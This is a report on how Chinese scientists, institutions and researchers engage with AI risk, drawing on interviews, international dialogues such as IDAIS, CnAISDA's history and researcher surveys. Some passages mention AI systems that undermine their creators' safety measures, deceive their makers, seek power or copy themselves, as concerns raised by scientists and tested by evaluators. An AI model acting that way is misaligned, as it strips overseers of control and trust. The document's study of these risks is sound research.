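A more cynical reading is that warnings about AI help companies attract investment, because a company that calls its product dangerous also tells investors that the product is powerful. Transformer calls this "safety-washing". Executives warn of catastrophe, then present themselves as the responsible people who must build the technology before somebody worse does. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* found this paradox at the centre of Anthropic, whose founders believe they can lead on safety only by building advanced models themselves.

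Regulation could also help large companies, which can afford lawyers and safety tests that start-ups cannot. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact*, reports that critics have accused Anthropic of using safety and regulation to consolidate its power and raise its valuation. Publicity for the podcast *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* makes a geopolitical criticism, describing AI safety as rooted largely in the American fear that an authoritarian China will build AGI first. If so, part of what looks like American concern for humanity is concern about China, which Chinese researchers could hardly be expected to share.

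Several facts count against the cynical reading. The alarm is older than the companies, so they cannot have invented it as advertising, though they may have found it useful. The AI Security Institute has no product to sell, and it found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it tested. Speaking out has also hurt Anthropic's relations with the Trump administration. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, annoyed officials by predicting that AI would eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, and the company then angered them by lobbying against a moratorium on state AI laws. Anthropic was also paying economists to study the effects on jobs, with 20 to 50 outside grants of up to $50,000 each, though a cynic could call such small sums cheap publicity for a company its size.

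AI companies often press their staff to be reassuring. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that staff faced "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Another former employee remembered policy, legal and communications staff checking papers for anything unflattering. If the companies were using alarm as marketing, those reviewers should have welcomed papers with gloomy findings. Perhaps executives like broad warnings about the distant future, which make the technology sound impressive, but dislike specific findings about the products they are selling.

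Joint spending by the companies gives some support to the sceptics. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with philanthropic partners, put just over $10 million into a shared fund for safety research that began in late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Coefficient Giving spent fifteen times as much on technical safety in 2025 alone. The fund does not include what the companies spend on their own safety teams.

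Anonymous opinions are a better test of sincerity than budgets. If the alarm were mainly public relations, company researchers should sound calmer when nobody can identify them. In anonymous interviews by Field and colleagues, company staff still described regular, serious discussion of recursive self-improvement. But they may have owned shares whose value depends on people believing in powerful AI, and calmer employees may have ignored the invitation.

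People who dismiss the danger also have interests. Mistral lobbied to soften the European Union's rules on general-purpose models, and a company that gives away its models, as Meta did while LeCun worked there, has reason to resist the idea that they are dangerous. A person's motives can help us decide how carefully to check an argument, but they don't affect how dangerous AI is.

Whether the suspicion is justified may matter less than its effect on the Chinese researchers. Someone who regards the American warnings as "fear marketing" has a ready reason to ignore them and keep training the model.

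## The view that Chinese researchers engage through other channels

Chinese engineers who dismiss American warnings about AI as marketing can hear similar warnings from a leading scientist in China. In 2024 Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had suddenly found a way to create a species many times more powerful than themselves. "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said, in remarks that Singer and colleagues quote.

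People who hold this view think the travellers looked in the wrong places. In China, raising concerns about AI in public is left to senior people. Professors and heads of public institutes warn of catastrophe, advise the state and sign international statements, while company engineers keep quiet. Singer and colleagues describe academics as one of the main routes by which policy ideas reach China's leaders. Senior academics who are worried about AI can therefore try to persuade officials, a route that interns lack. Nathan Labenz's findings in Chinese universities fit this account.

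### What the senior scientists argue

Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* profiles three Chinese scientists, mostly from speeches they gave in Chinese to Chinese audiences. Huang Tiejun chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed research institute. In a 2015 article, he argued that nothing fundamental stops machines from surpassing the human brain, and that they could then improve themselves recursively. He was hopeful because he thought a "superbrain" might be less narrow-minded than people, but he admitted that nobody yet knew whether it would be an angel or a devil.

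Huang now distinguishes sudden dangers from slow ones. The first atomic bomb frightened everyone at once, whereas pollution from chemical fertilisers built up over years and was hard to measure. He considers the flood of low-quality AI text a slow danger. He expects AGI around 2045 and has wondered aloud what will be left for people to do then.

In 2023 Huang signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4. Two years later an interviewer asked him whether safety and progress contradict each other. The Chinese word for "contradiction" combines "spear" and "shield", and Huang replied that people should build a stronger shield rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp. Logogram's writer points out that a pause would at least stop the sharpening for a while, and that BAAI has not produced much safety research.

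Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, worked at IBM in the United States for more than a decade. His "45-degree law" holds that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. Logogram suspects that he borrowed the idea from METR, which had published a similar graph shortly before. Zhou also wants developers to move from "making AI safe" after the fact to "making safe AI". To Logogram, his laboratory's main example, the model SafeWork-R1, seems to use much the same training methods as other reasoning models.

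Zhang Bo, who helped set up Tsinghua's AI group in 1978, thinks people have already lost control of AI. In a 2022 speech he said that everyone had expected this to happen only when machines approached human intelligence, but it had happened while their intelligence was still "so rudimentary". He was referring to neural networks that behave unreliably and that nobody can fully explain. He proposes a "third generation" of AI that would combine the explicit knowledge of old expert systems with learning from data. He also wants laws against deliberate misuse, and testing and supervision at every stage of development to prevent accidents. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

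Zhang and Zhou have a basic disagreement. Zhang believes a machine cannot become intelligent under complete human control, because intelligence requires some freedom and initiative. If he is right and safety means control, safety and capability may not be able to rise together at 45 degrees.

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is more pessimistic than any of these three. He has said that a superintelligence would see people as people see ants. In April 2026 he told a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders that there was no practical scientific way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. Both remarks appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), which MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, compiled to show that China is willing to cooperate. The selection therefore favours alarming and conciliatory quotations.

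Yao's concerns are broader. At an event in July 2026, he listed three categories of risk: misuse, loss of control over long periods, and "cognitive erosion", presumably the weakening of people's own thinking. He has also warned of a growing digital divide if a few countries or companies dominate AI, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for TMTPost.

Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor of public policy who advises the State Council, has worked more on institutions than on predictions. He chaired the advisory body that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including one that AI stay under human control at all times. According to Euronews (2025), he argues that rivals share an interest in safety, just as no government wants a nuclear accident in an opposing country. On the panel with Sanders, he complained that existing international agreements on AI were too fragmented to work well.

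These are considered views, and several of the scientists have held them for years. But Logogram's writer, who is sympathetic, doubts whether they are "sophisticated", the word Lambert used. Huang and six colleagues published a paper in 2021 on the dangers of AGI. It recommends evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give machines human values, then a paragraph later calls the approach extremely difficult. It seems to the writer that these ideas have not been challenged as hard as American ones are on forums and in group chats.

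### One word for safety and security

Part of the confusion about China comes from the word *anquan*, which means both safety and security. Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) explains that it covers keeping AI under human control, protecting AI systems from hackers, and controlling what they produce. Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, said it is sometimes unclear which meaning applies in a policy document. He avoids choosing in his newsletter, ChinAI, where *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* uses "safety/security" throughout for the work of a state research institute.

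Chinese regulators usually use *anquan* more narrowly than English speakers use "safety" or "security." Contacts close to the regulators told Graylin and colleagues that in practice "safety" meant security and the control of information. A developer who says his company takes *anquan* seriously may mean that its chatbot won't discuss forbidden politics. The same test suite can cover both political content and physical dangers. Singer and colleagues describe Chinese evaluators checking whether a model produces content that harms the country's image and whether it could help someone make a dangerous chemical.

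Outsiders can therefore mistake censorship for safety research or dismiss safety research as censorship. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against the first mistake, arguing that important parts of the state's idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Ding is more hopeful. He thinks security rules, such as the national register of algorithms that China introduced in 2022, can become building blocks for dealing with more advanced AI.

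The ambiguity of *anquan* may also help the scientists. The Party already cares about *anquan*, so a professor who fears that AI could cause human extinction can ask for money and attention in its name, and no official will question the term. By July 2026 the official meaning seemed to be widening. After Xi Jinping spoke about loss of control at the Shanghai conference, a leading AI safety researcher joked to Paul Triolo that the speech's safety passages "could have been written by me".

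### How China got its own safety institute

The best example of scientists influencing the state is the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues reconstructed its history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and media reports.

A small group of Chinese scientists began to worry about catastrophic risks from AI in the late 2010s. Foreign events gave them standing in China. In May 2023 Chinese academics and industry leaders signed a one-sentence American statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November, despite objections, Britain invited China to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where China signed a declaration on potentially catastrophic harm from AI. Britain and the United States also announced the first government institutes for AI safety there, and several well-connected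 Chinese experts wanted China to have one.

In June 2024 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, discussed the idea with Chinese panellists at BAAI's annual conference, several of whom were enthusiastic. A month later the Party's leaders met for the Third Plenum, which sets economic and social plans for the next five years, and called for a system to supervise AI safety. This encouraged the scientists, but the word *anquan* again made the leaders' meaning unclear. The official explanation mentioned employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, whereas a provincial official's article in the People's Daily mentioned "frontier safety technology".

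Several groups then competed to become China's national AI safety institute. Organisations appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and several websites claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute. In September 2024, Zeng Yi showed the United Nations a slide about a Chinese research network. Meanwhile, other countries' institutes formed an international network without China, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025).

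CnAISDA finally launched in February 2025, at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. It is a coalition of existing bodies, so the government did not have to choose one of them. Tsinghua is at the centre, and the other founders include Peking University, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zeng's institute at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. One member, a centre for industrial development, has little connection to AI and may be there to argue for economic growth. The founding document proposes early warning thresholds for AI systems that "may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The English name puts "safety" before "development", an order reversed in the Chinese name.

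When Singer and colleagues studied the association, it had no staff, budget or Chinese-language website of its own, while the British institute had started with £50 million a year. They concluded that the association existed mainly to represent China abroad, and that the government probably supported it more because it wanted to take part in international discussions than because it feared AI. Without a Chinese-language website, the association was also unlikely to reach engineers at Moonshot.

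Later in 2025, the same three writers returned to the subject in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in AI Frontiers. By then, CnAISDA had organised several well-attended panels at that year's Shanghai conference, and Chinese companies had renewed their voluntary safety pledges under its name. DeepSeek had signed the first version of the pledges but did not sign the second. One of CnAISDA's sessions was the conference's first plenary on AI safety, according to the *Special Edition* of Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China.

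In July 2026, seventeen months after its launch, the association's work was still mostly meetings. That month it brought together more than 70 people for a closed-door evening on testing and standards, where Yao gave his list of three risks. Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) lists participants from six other countries as well as foreign embassy staff, and describes the association as a platform for dialogue and cooperation.

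It is harder to tell whether its members have influenced China's leaders. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. That July, Zheng Nanning, the expert who had briefed the Politburo, said publicly that recursively self-improving AI could escape human control. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the leaders had heard about the danger from a scientist who took it seriously.

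### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Chinese and Western scientists have also met five times since 2023 to agree on joint statements. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of Baidu, started these International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the first four statements. Tsinghua University published the fifth in full in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

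| Meeting | What the signatories asked for | Some Chinese signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Bans on AI that autonomously copies or improves itself, seeks power or deceives its makers, or that helps people build weapons of mass destruction or launch cyberattacks | Yao, Huang Tiejun, Xue Lan, Zeng, Zhang Peng of Z.ai, Li Hang of ByteDance |
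| Venice, September 2024 | Recognition of AI safety as a global public good, emergency agreements between states, and more research on checking developers' claims | Yao, Xue, Zeng, Tang Jie of Z.ai |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory safety evaluations and monitoring, red lines that others can verify, and systems that are safe by design | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue, Zhu Yibo of StepFun |
| London, April 2026 | Joint prevention of cyberattacks and biological attacks that use AI | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin |

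The statements have become more specific. The first referred in general terms to "unacceptable risks to humanity." By 2025 the signatories said that some existing AI systems had shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety measures. In London they predicted that within a year groups with very little capacity would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that had previously required a state.

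The London statement also asks for measures that would be awkward for China. The signatories want governments and developers to agree on levels of cyberattack ability that would trigger testing and delay a model's release, and they want a legal agreement to enforce this. They consider delays particularly important for open-weight models, which Chinese companies lead the world in releasing, because developers cannot recall them after release. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who is CnAISDA's main public spokesperson, had defended open models against Bengio's warnings in 2025, arguing that they may be easier to misuse but that their openness helps people find problems. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed a statement closer to Bengio's position.

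All five dialogues dealt with loss of control, weapons, cyberattacks or how to prevent them. The signatories made no requests about wages or jobs and did not discuss who profits from AI. If the dialogues are one of the main channels through which Chinese scientists engage, they explain only the part of Lambert's observation that concerns catastrophe. Chinese economists and union officials do write about jobs, but they are not AI researchers.

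### From a few volunteers to a testing laboratory

In January 2024, Sixth Tone reported that Fu Jie, then a visiting scholar in Hong Kong, was one of a small number of people in China researching AI safety. He spent less than 30% of his time on it because he could not find enough funding. He said the work depended on researchers' own motivation and did little for their careers. According to Concordia, the state had made no major investment in AI safety. Senior figures were already calling for fixed shares of resources to go to safety. Zhang Ya-Qin suggested 10% of capital, Kai-Fu Lee a fifth of researchers, and Yao and Xue Lan, with foreign colleagues, a third of research funding.

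Nobody reached those shares, but Fu Jie's career suggests that things have changed. In July 2025, a research scientist of that name at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, apparently the same person, signed the dialogues' Shanghai statement.

His new employer, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, had just published the most substantial Chinese work of this kind. With Concordia, it wrote a detailed process for monitoring and managing the risks of the strongest models, then tested Chinese and foreign models against it. Chinese evaluators had previously done little work on whether AI systems strategically deceive people or help spread weapons of mass destruction. AI Frontiers reports that the laboratory ran its tests with Inspect, software that Britain's AI Security Institute developed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted how similar the work was to British and American evaluations in its methods and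 the risks it covered.

A Chinese laboratory's use of Inspect supports the argument that some Chinese researchers share Western concerns, since a laboratory interested only in censorship would not need it. It also suggests that Chinese safety researchers, like Chinese model builders, follow the leaders, adopting tools and graphs that British and American groups devised first.

Triolo saw signs in 2026 of a division of labour inside China. Researchers in Shanghai build the technical tools, including OpenCompass, a set of hundreds of tests for comparing models. Zeng's group in Beijing works on which risks to test for, and its own benchmark includes catastrophic and existential risks. AI Safety in China reported that other Chinese researchers have measured the risk of AI agents copying themselves. Zhou now chairs a working group on AI safety at one of the national standards committees, and told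 its first meeting in March 2026 to anticipate frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China.

However, the Shanghai laboratory trains models itself, receives government support and sells services, which gives it a conflict of interest when it evaluates competitors. Triolo found little public evidence that it can require Alibaba or DeepSeek to hand over a model before release. Its researchers can measure dangers but cannot make anyone act on them. Concordia's monitoring suggests that the dangers are growing. In August 2026 AI Safety in China reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

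### Whether a few professors speak for the engineers

Yao, Zhang Bo and the others don't train the models that Lambert's hosts were training. The signatories of the first four dialogues include nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba. This view is therefore largely compatible with Lambert's observation about company researchers, and conflicts only with generalizing from them to China as a whole.

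Most of the Western signatories are professors too, which weakens the objection as a contrast with the United States. The lists include four senior people from Chinese companies that develop models: Zhang Peng and Tang Jie of Z.ai, Li Hang of ByteDance and Zhu Yibo of StepFun. The only employee of an American frontier laboratory is Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who signed twice. The organisers chose whom to invite and held two of those four meetings in China, so the numbers don't show that Chinese companies care more. Still, some Chinese laboratory leaders have publicly endorsed strong statements about extreme risk.

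The signatories also include younger researchers, among them assistant professors at Tsinghua and Peking University and Chen Xin, a doctoral student in Zurich. Yao also runs an elite undergraduate programme whose graduates go on to some of China's leading AI start-ups. Some of the engineers who have stayed quiet may have taken his classes, but nobody seems to have asked them whether he influenced their views.

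A second objection is that signing a statement requires little of the signer. Zhang Peng signed the Beijing statement, which calls for a ban on AI that improves itself autonomously, yet he wants Z.ai's own models to improve themselves. He could reply that his engineers would remain in charge, so the system would not be autonomous. But the episode suggests that an executive can endorse a ban without changing his plans.

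Logogram suggests that some Chinese experts may talk about safety partly to join a global class of visionaries, and that this is more likely when their interest is recent and shallow. It rejects the suspicion that the talk is propaganda for foreigners, because most of it is in Chinese and nobody promotes it abroad. Zhang Ya-Qin said in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that many governments, including China's, had drawn on the dialogues when making policy. As one of the founders, he has an interest in saying this, but the Chinese officials who met the scientists in Beijing did welcome their red lines.

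Politics limits these channels as well. China Media Project argues that the Party's aims for AI as a source of national strength severely constrain individual scientists. Logogram agrees that experts avoid contradicting Party guidelines, but thinks they have considerable freedom on subjects where the leadership is undecided. Loss of control has been one of these subjects, which may be why professors have been able to discuss it so freely. They have not criticised the state's own use of AI, whereas Lao Dongyan did and censors deleted her posts.

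## Whether researchers' opinions differ by country

Professors signing international statements and engineers speaking in front of a press officer know that others are watching. Researchers answer surveys alone, so surveys should give better evidence of what they think. Several teams have collected thousands of survey answers since 2016, but they mostly studied AI researchers as a whole and published few comparisons between countries. None sampled the staff of Chinese and American laboratories separately.

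### The worries researchers name unprompted

The largest survey comes from University College London (UCL) and is reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). In June and July 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers. The paper reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. It analyses 4,260 responses, about 4.3% of the people invited.

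The team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), careless or wrong use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Concentrated power and inequality each came up in just under 4% of answers, and only 3.4% of respondents named existential risk.

Of the respondents who gave a country, about 8% (roughly 300 people) worked in China and a quarter worked in the United States. The paper compares women with men, companies with universities, and people who think AGI is inevitable with people who don't, but it doesn't compare China with the United States. The only country the team compared with the rest was Britain, and researchers based there did not differ much. The questionnaire was in English and went to people who publish in English, so it would have missed many engineers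 at Chinese companies.

A breakdown of the worries by country would not show much about existential risk, since 3.4% of 300 people is about ten. It would be more useful for the tick-box questions that everyone answered. For example, two thirds of all respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects. If far fewer researchers in China agreed, that would support Kevin Xu's impression that they leave it to the government to prevent harm. With 300 respondents, the figure for China would be accurate to within about six percentage points.

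About 13% of respondents left the box about their worries blank, and that share would also be worth comparing across countries. A higher share in China would be the closest written equivalent of the silence that Nathan Lambert met in Beijing, although some people might skip the question because they dislike writing in English.

Although the results aren't broken down by country, they suggest that some habits visitors noticed in China are common across the profession. O'Donovan and colleagues see signs of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists answer for research and society answers for how people use it. Nearly a quarter of the written worries were about what users do with AI. According to UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey, researchers want AI to reflect human values but don't pay attention to social science.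 One of Lambert's readers made a similar complaint about Chinese engineers, and it apparently applies outside China too.

Optimism about AI isn't unique to Chinese researchers either. In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

### Forecasts by people who studied in Asia

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has published three surveys of researchers' forecasts. In 2016 and 2022 it contacted people who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and in 2023 it added four more conferences and journals.

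| Round | Answers | Response rate | Year by which AI has a 50% chance of beating people at every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2022 | about 700 | 17% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |

The organisers split some answers by the region where respondents took their first degree. In 2016, those who studied in Asia expected AI to beat humans at every task within about 30 years, while those who studied in North America expected it to take about 74. The figures for China and the United States were 28 and 76 years. This is the only direct comparison of the two countries in any of the AI Impacts rounds described here, and it goes against the idea that Chinese researchers are calm because they think powerful AI is far away.

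*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller gap in 2023. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected AI of this kind 11 years earlier than all other respondents combined. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 10%, compared with 5% among those who had studied in North America or Europe.

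The difference in medians may be less meaningful than it looks, because people answer such questions in round numbers, and a few changed answers can move a median from 5% to 10%. On a broader question about the long-run effects of human-level AI, people who had studied in Asia and the North American group both gave a median of 5% to an "extremely bad" outcome. For an "extremely good" outcome, the Asian group's median was 15% and the North American group's was 10%. So the Asian group seems to have been more optimistic than the North American group but no less afraid of catastrophe.

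These results are hard to reconcile with the Chinese scepticism about an intelligence explosion that people described to Field and colleagues. But "Asia" in the AI Impacts figures includes India, Japan, South Korea and many other countries, and the 2023 paper doesn't separate people who stayed in Asia from those who moved to California after their first degree. The forecasts are therefore much better evidence about people who studied in Asia and publish at the leading conferences than about the staff of a Beijing start-up.

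### How wording and response rates affect the answers

To limit bias in who answered, AI Impacts told people only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress" and paid each participant $50. Afterwards it looked up samples of people who had and hadn't answered. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to answer as the average person on the list, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. The survey therefore underrepresents the company researchers Lambert was writing about and, slightly, people in Asia.

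A bigger concern is that the forecasts depend heavily on wording. The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Others, asked about every *occupation*, gave the same chance by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Asking people to name a year for a given probability produced a forecast of 17 years, while asking for the probability by a given year produced one of 34 years.

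The answers to the extinction questions are similarly odd. One group gave a mean estimate of 16.2% for the chance that future AI advances would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. Another group gave a mean estimate of 19.4% for the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI. The second number should be lower, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause these outcomes. Different people answered each question, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but mentioning control presumably made the danger easier to imagine.

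O'Donovan and colleagues think the whole approach is mistaken because AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had special insight into the future, and because asking for a probability of extinction hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They also point out that the organisation focuses on existential risk. Grace and colleagues concede that AI researchers have no unusual skill at forecasting, but think their knowledge of the field still makes their guesses useful.

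The UCL team also has preferences, and wants policymakers to concentrate on the harms that already concern the public rather than "speculating on future potential risks". Its open question allowed only one worry, so it was always likely to produce a low figure for extinction. Each team chose a question that suits its own view of the field. This doesn't make either result wrong, but quoting one without the other is unwise.

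### Why 3% and 38–51% can both be true

In the UCL survey, about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry. In the AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Someone who read only one of these surveys would think either that almost no AI researchers worry about extinction or that nearly half of them do.

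Suppose the same 100 researchers answered both surveys, and 40 of them put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. In the UCL survey, each of the 40 then names the *one* thing that worries them most. Three name extinction, and the other 37 name fake videos, criminals or unemployment, because they consider those harms certain or already see them happening. All 40 have been consistent, since a person can think extinction has a 10% chance of happening and still worry more about something else.

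The two teams also counted differently. The UCL team had separate categories for existential risk, controlling AI or aligning it with human values (4.0% of answers), superintelligence, unspecified fears about safety, and people losing control over their lives. Together these make up at most 12% of answers, and probably less, because one answer could belong to as many as three categories. The UCL team would probably have put a fear that terrorists would use AI to make a virus under "malicious use", but someone with that fear could have given AI Impacts a high probability of extinction.

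The surveys' results are closer when AI Impacts asks a question more like UCL's. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much concern each of eleven possible harms deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked highest, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 71% chose one of those answers for worsening inequality.

The answers from the 37 people in the example are still strange. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, which is far worse than the harm from fake videos. If they believed their estimate, many of them should have named extinction first. Some probably did believe it but answered with whatever was on their minds that day. Others may have made up a number to fill in a form. Only about 10% of the AI Impacts respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of machines smarter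 than people. Many of the probabilities are therefore not considered views, and they are poor evidence of engagement in Lambert's sense.

This matters for comparisons between countries because a visitor's question over tea in Beijing is open-ended, like UCL's. Comparing the silence that follows with the 38–51% from AI Impacts doesn't show that Americans are far more worried. An American engineer with no interest in the subject would probably also say little over tea, but would type in a number if paid $50 to fill in a form.

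### The students at Tsinghua and Peking University

Surveys of researchers inside China are rare, so a survey of Chinese students has attracted more attention than it might otherwise have. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. They recruited through Treehole, a pair of online forums, each open only to current students of its university, and paid each participant 3 to 20 yuan. They don't give a response rate, which would be hard to calculate for a forum questionnaire.

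Most of these students were presumably not AI researchers, but laboratories hire interns from universities like theirs. Corvino and Li conclude that the students were less worried about an existential threat from AI than people in Europe and the United States were. Corvino and Li compare most of their results with American polls of the general public.

| Subject | Chinese students, 2024 | American adults, earlier polls |
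|---|---|---|
| AI does more good than harm | 80% agreed | 35% agreed |
| Pausing the largest AI systems for six months | 35% in favour | 51–61% in favour |
| Government regulation of AI | 85% in favour | 55–82% in favour |
| AI becoming more intelligent than people | 50% agreed that it will | 67% thought it at least moderately likely |
| AI threatening the human race | 17% agreed | 44% thought it somewhat or very likely |
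| Worry about AI's effects on daily life | 49% little or not at all worried | 72% little or not at all worried |

The first five rows mostly fit the conclusion, but the questions or answer options differ between the two countries. For example, Corvino and Li asked the students how worried they were that AI could threaten the human race and reported the results as agreement or disagreement. They compared these results with American estimates of how likely extinction was, but someone can think extinction is likely without worrying about it.

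The last row is different because Corvino and Li copied the question word for word from a poll by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. On that question, the Chinese students were more worried than the American adults. About 31% of the students said they were concerned, and 20% were neutral or unsure. Corvino and Li accurately describe the students as leaning towards unconcerned, like the Americans but less strongly. The result doesn't support the claim that Chinese students worry less about AI in general.

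It doesn't prove the opposite either. The American poll was about a year older, and AI changes a lot in a year. Its respondents were adults of all ages, whereas students about to look for work have more reason to wonder what AI will do to their lives. Corvino and Li also describe the students' calm answers as "somewhat or not at all worried", so the answer options may not have matched exactly even here. Worry about one's own life and worry about extinction may also be separate, and students could easily have more of one and less of the other.

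The students ranked misaligned AI as a less likely cause of human extinction than nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change or pandemics. American adults also ranked AI last when Rethink Priorities asked them almost the same question. The two groups differ less on this question than in the table, where the figures are 17% and 44%.

The students' answers also give some evidence about whether they were afraid to speak openly. When Corvino and Li asked which risk from AI concerned them most, 27% put surveillance and loss of privacy first, the largest share, and existential risk came second. The state carries out most surveillance in China, so at least a quarter of the students were willing to choose an answer that officials might dislike, even though they had given their WeChat IDs to get paid. However, some of them may have been thinking of surveillance by companies, and Corvino and Li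 warn that others may have given the answers they thought acceptable, especially on regulation.

### An older survey of Chinese scholars

Corvino and Li also cite a survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing organisation run by Zeng Yi. Its participants were young and middle-aged students and scholars in AI-related fields, so it is closer to a survey of Chinese researchers than Corvino and Li's own survey is. The questions were about "strong AI", a broad term that included AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence. By May 2023 the centre had reported that 76% of participants thought people could achieve it. Most did not expect it before 2050, and about 90% reportedly expected it only after 2120.

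The dates don't fit together well, since there is little reason to report "not before 2050" if nine in ten people chose a date seventy years later. Taken at face value, though, they support Kyle Chan's argument that people in Chinese AI think takeoff is distant. They are also the opposite of the AI Impacts results, in which people who had studied in Asia expected human-level AI sooner than others.

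Several things could explain the conflict. Scholars who stayed in China may really be more sceptical than Asian graduates who publish at American-led conferences. Respondents may also have taken "strong AI", which included superintelligence, to mean much more than doing every task better and more cheaply than a worker. The people who answered AI Impacts in October 2023 had seen about a year of ChatGPT, which may have influenced their answers. Without asking both groups the same question at the same time, nobody can tell which explanation matters most.

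Wording had a large effect in another of the centre's surveys, which covered only Chinese respondents. About 27% supported a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and fewer than 6% supported pausing all research into large models. But 91% wanted every large model used in public services to follow a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance. Someone could cite this survey to claim either that Chinese people oppose slowing AI down or that they overwhelmingly want rules for it.

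### Training, workplace and employer

In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers who trained in Asia forecast earlier dates than others and were at least as worried. If a Chinese or Asian upbringing made people indifferent to long-term risk, these researchers should have given lower risk estimates in private. Their answers are some evidence that the workplace or political setting matters more than upbringing, though the evidence would be stronger if the figures separated China from the rest of Asia.

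Neither O'Donovan and colleagues nor Grace and colleagues report opinions by country of work, although both had that information for at least some respondents. The argument about Chinese laboratories depends on this comparison more than any other.

Researchers' opinions seem to differ little between universities and industry. In the AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% in both. Karanam, who did most of the coding of the UCL survey answers, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share naming existential risk, 3%, was also consistent between the two. Company researchers were a little more likely to name jobs as their main worry (9% against 7%), and more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI.

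This may not contradict the interviews by Field and colleagues, in which staff at frontier companies talked about self-improving AI constantly and professors rarely did. "Industry" in a large survey covers everyone from Google DeepMind to a bank's fraud department. Frontier laboratories employ a small fraction of all AI researchers, and people in industry were the least likely to answer the AI Impacts survey, so frontier researchers could hold extreme views without moving the average.

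Researchers' opinions differ much more by specialism than by country. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives separate results for AI safety researchers, academics and engineers, who rated their agreement with various statements from 1 to 5. Safety researchers averaged 1.9 on the statement that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, while academics and engineers both averaged close to 3. Overall, 42% agreed with the statement, and answers to it correlated closely with answers to other questions. Believing that AGI is far away does seem to make people calmer, as Chan argues about China, but this applies to AI experts in general.

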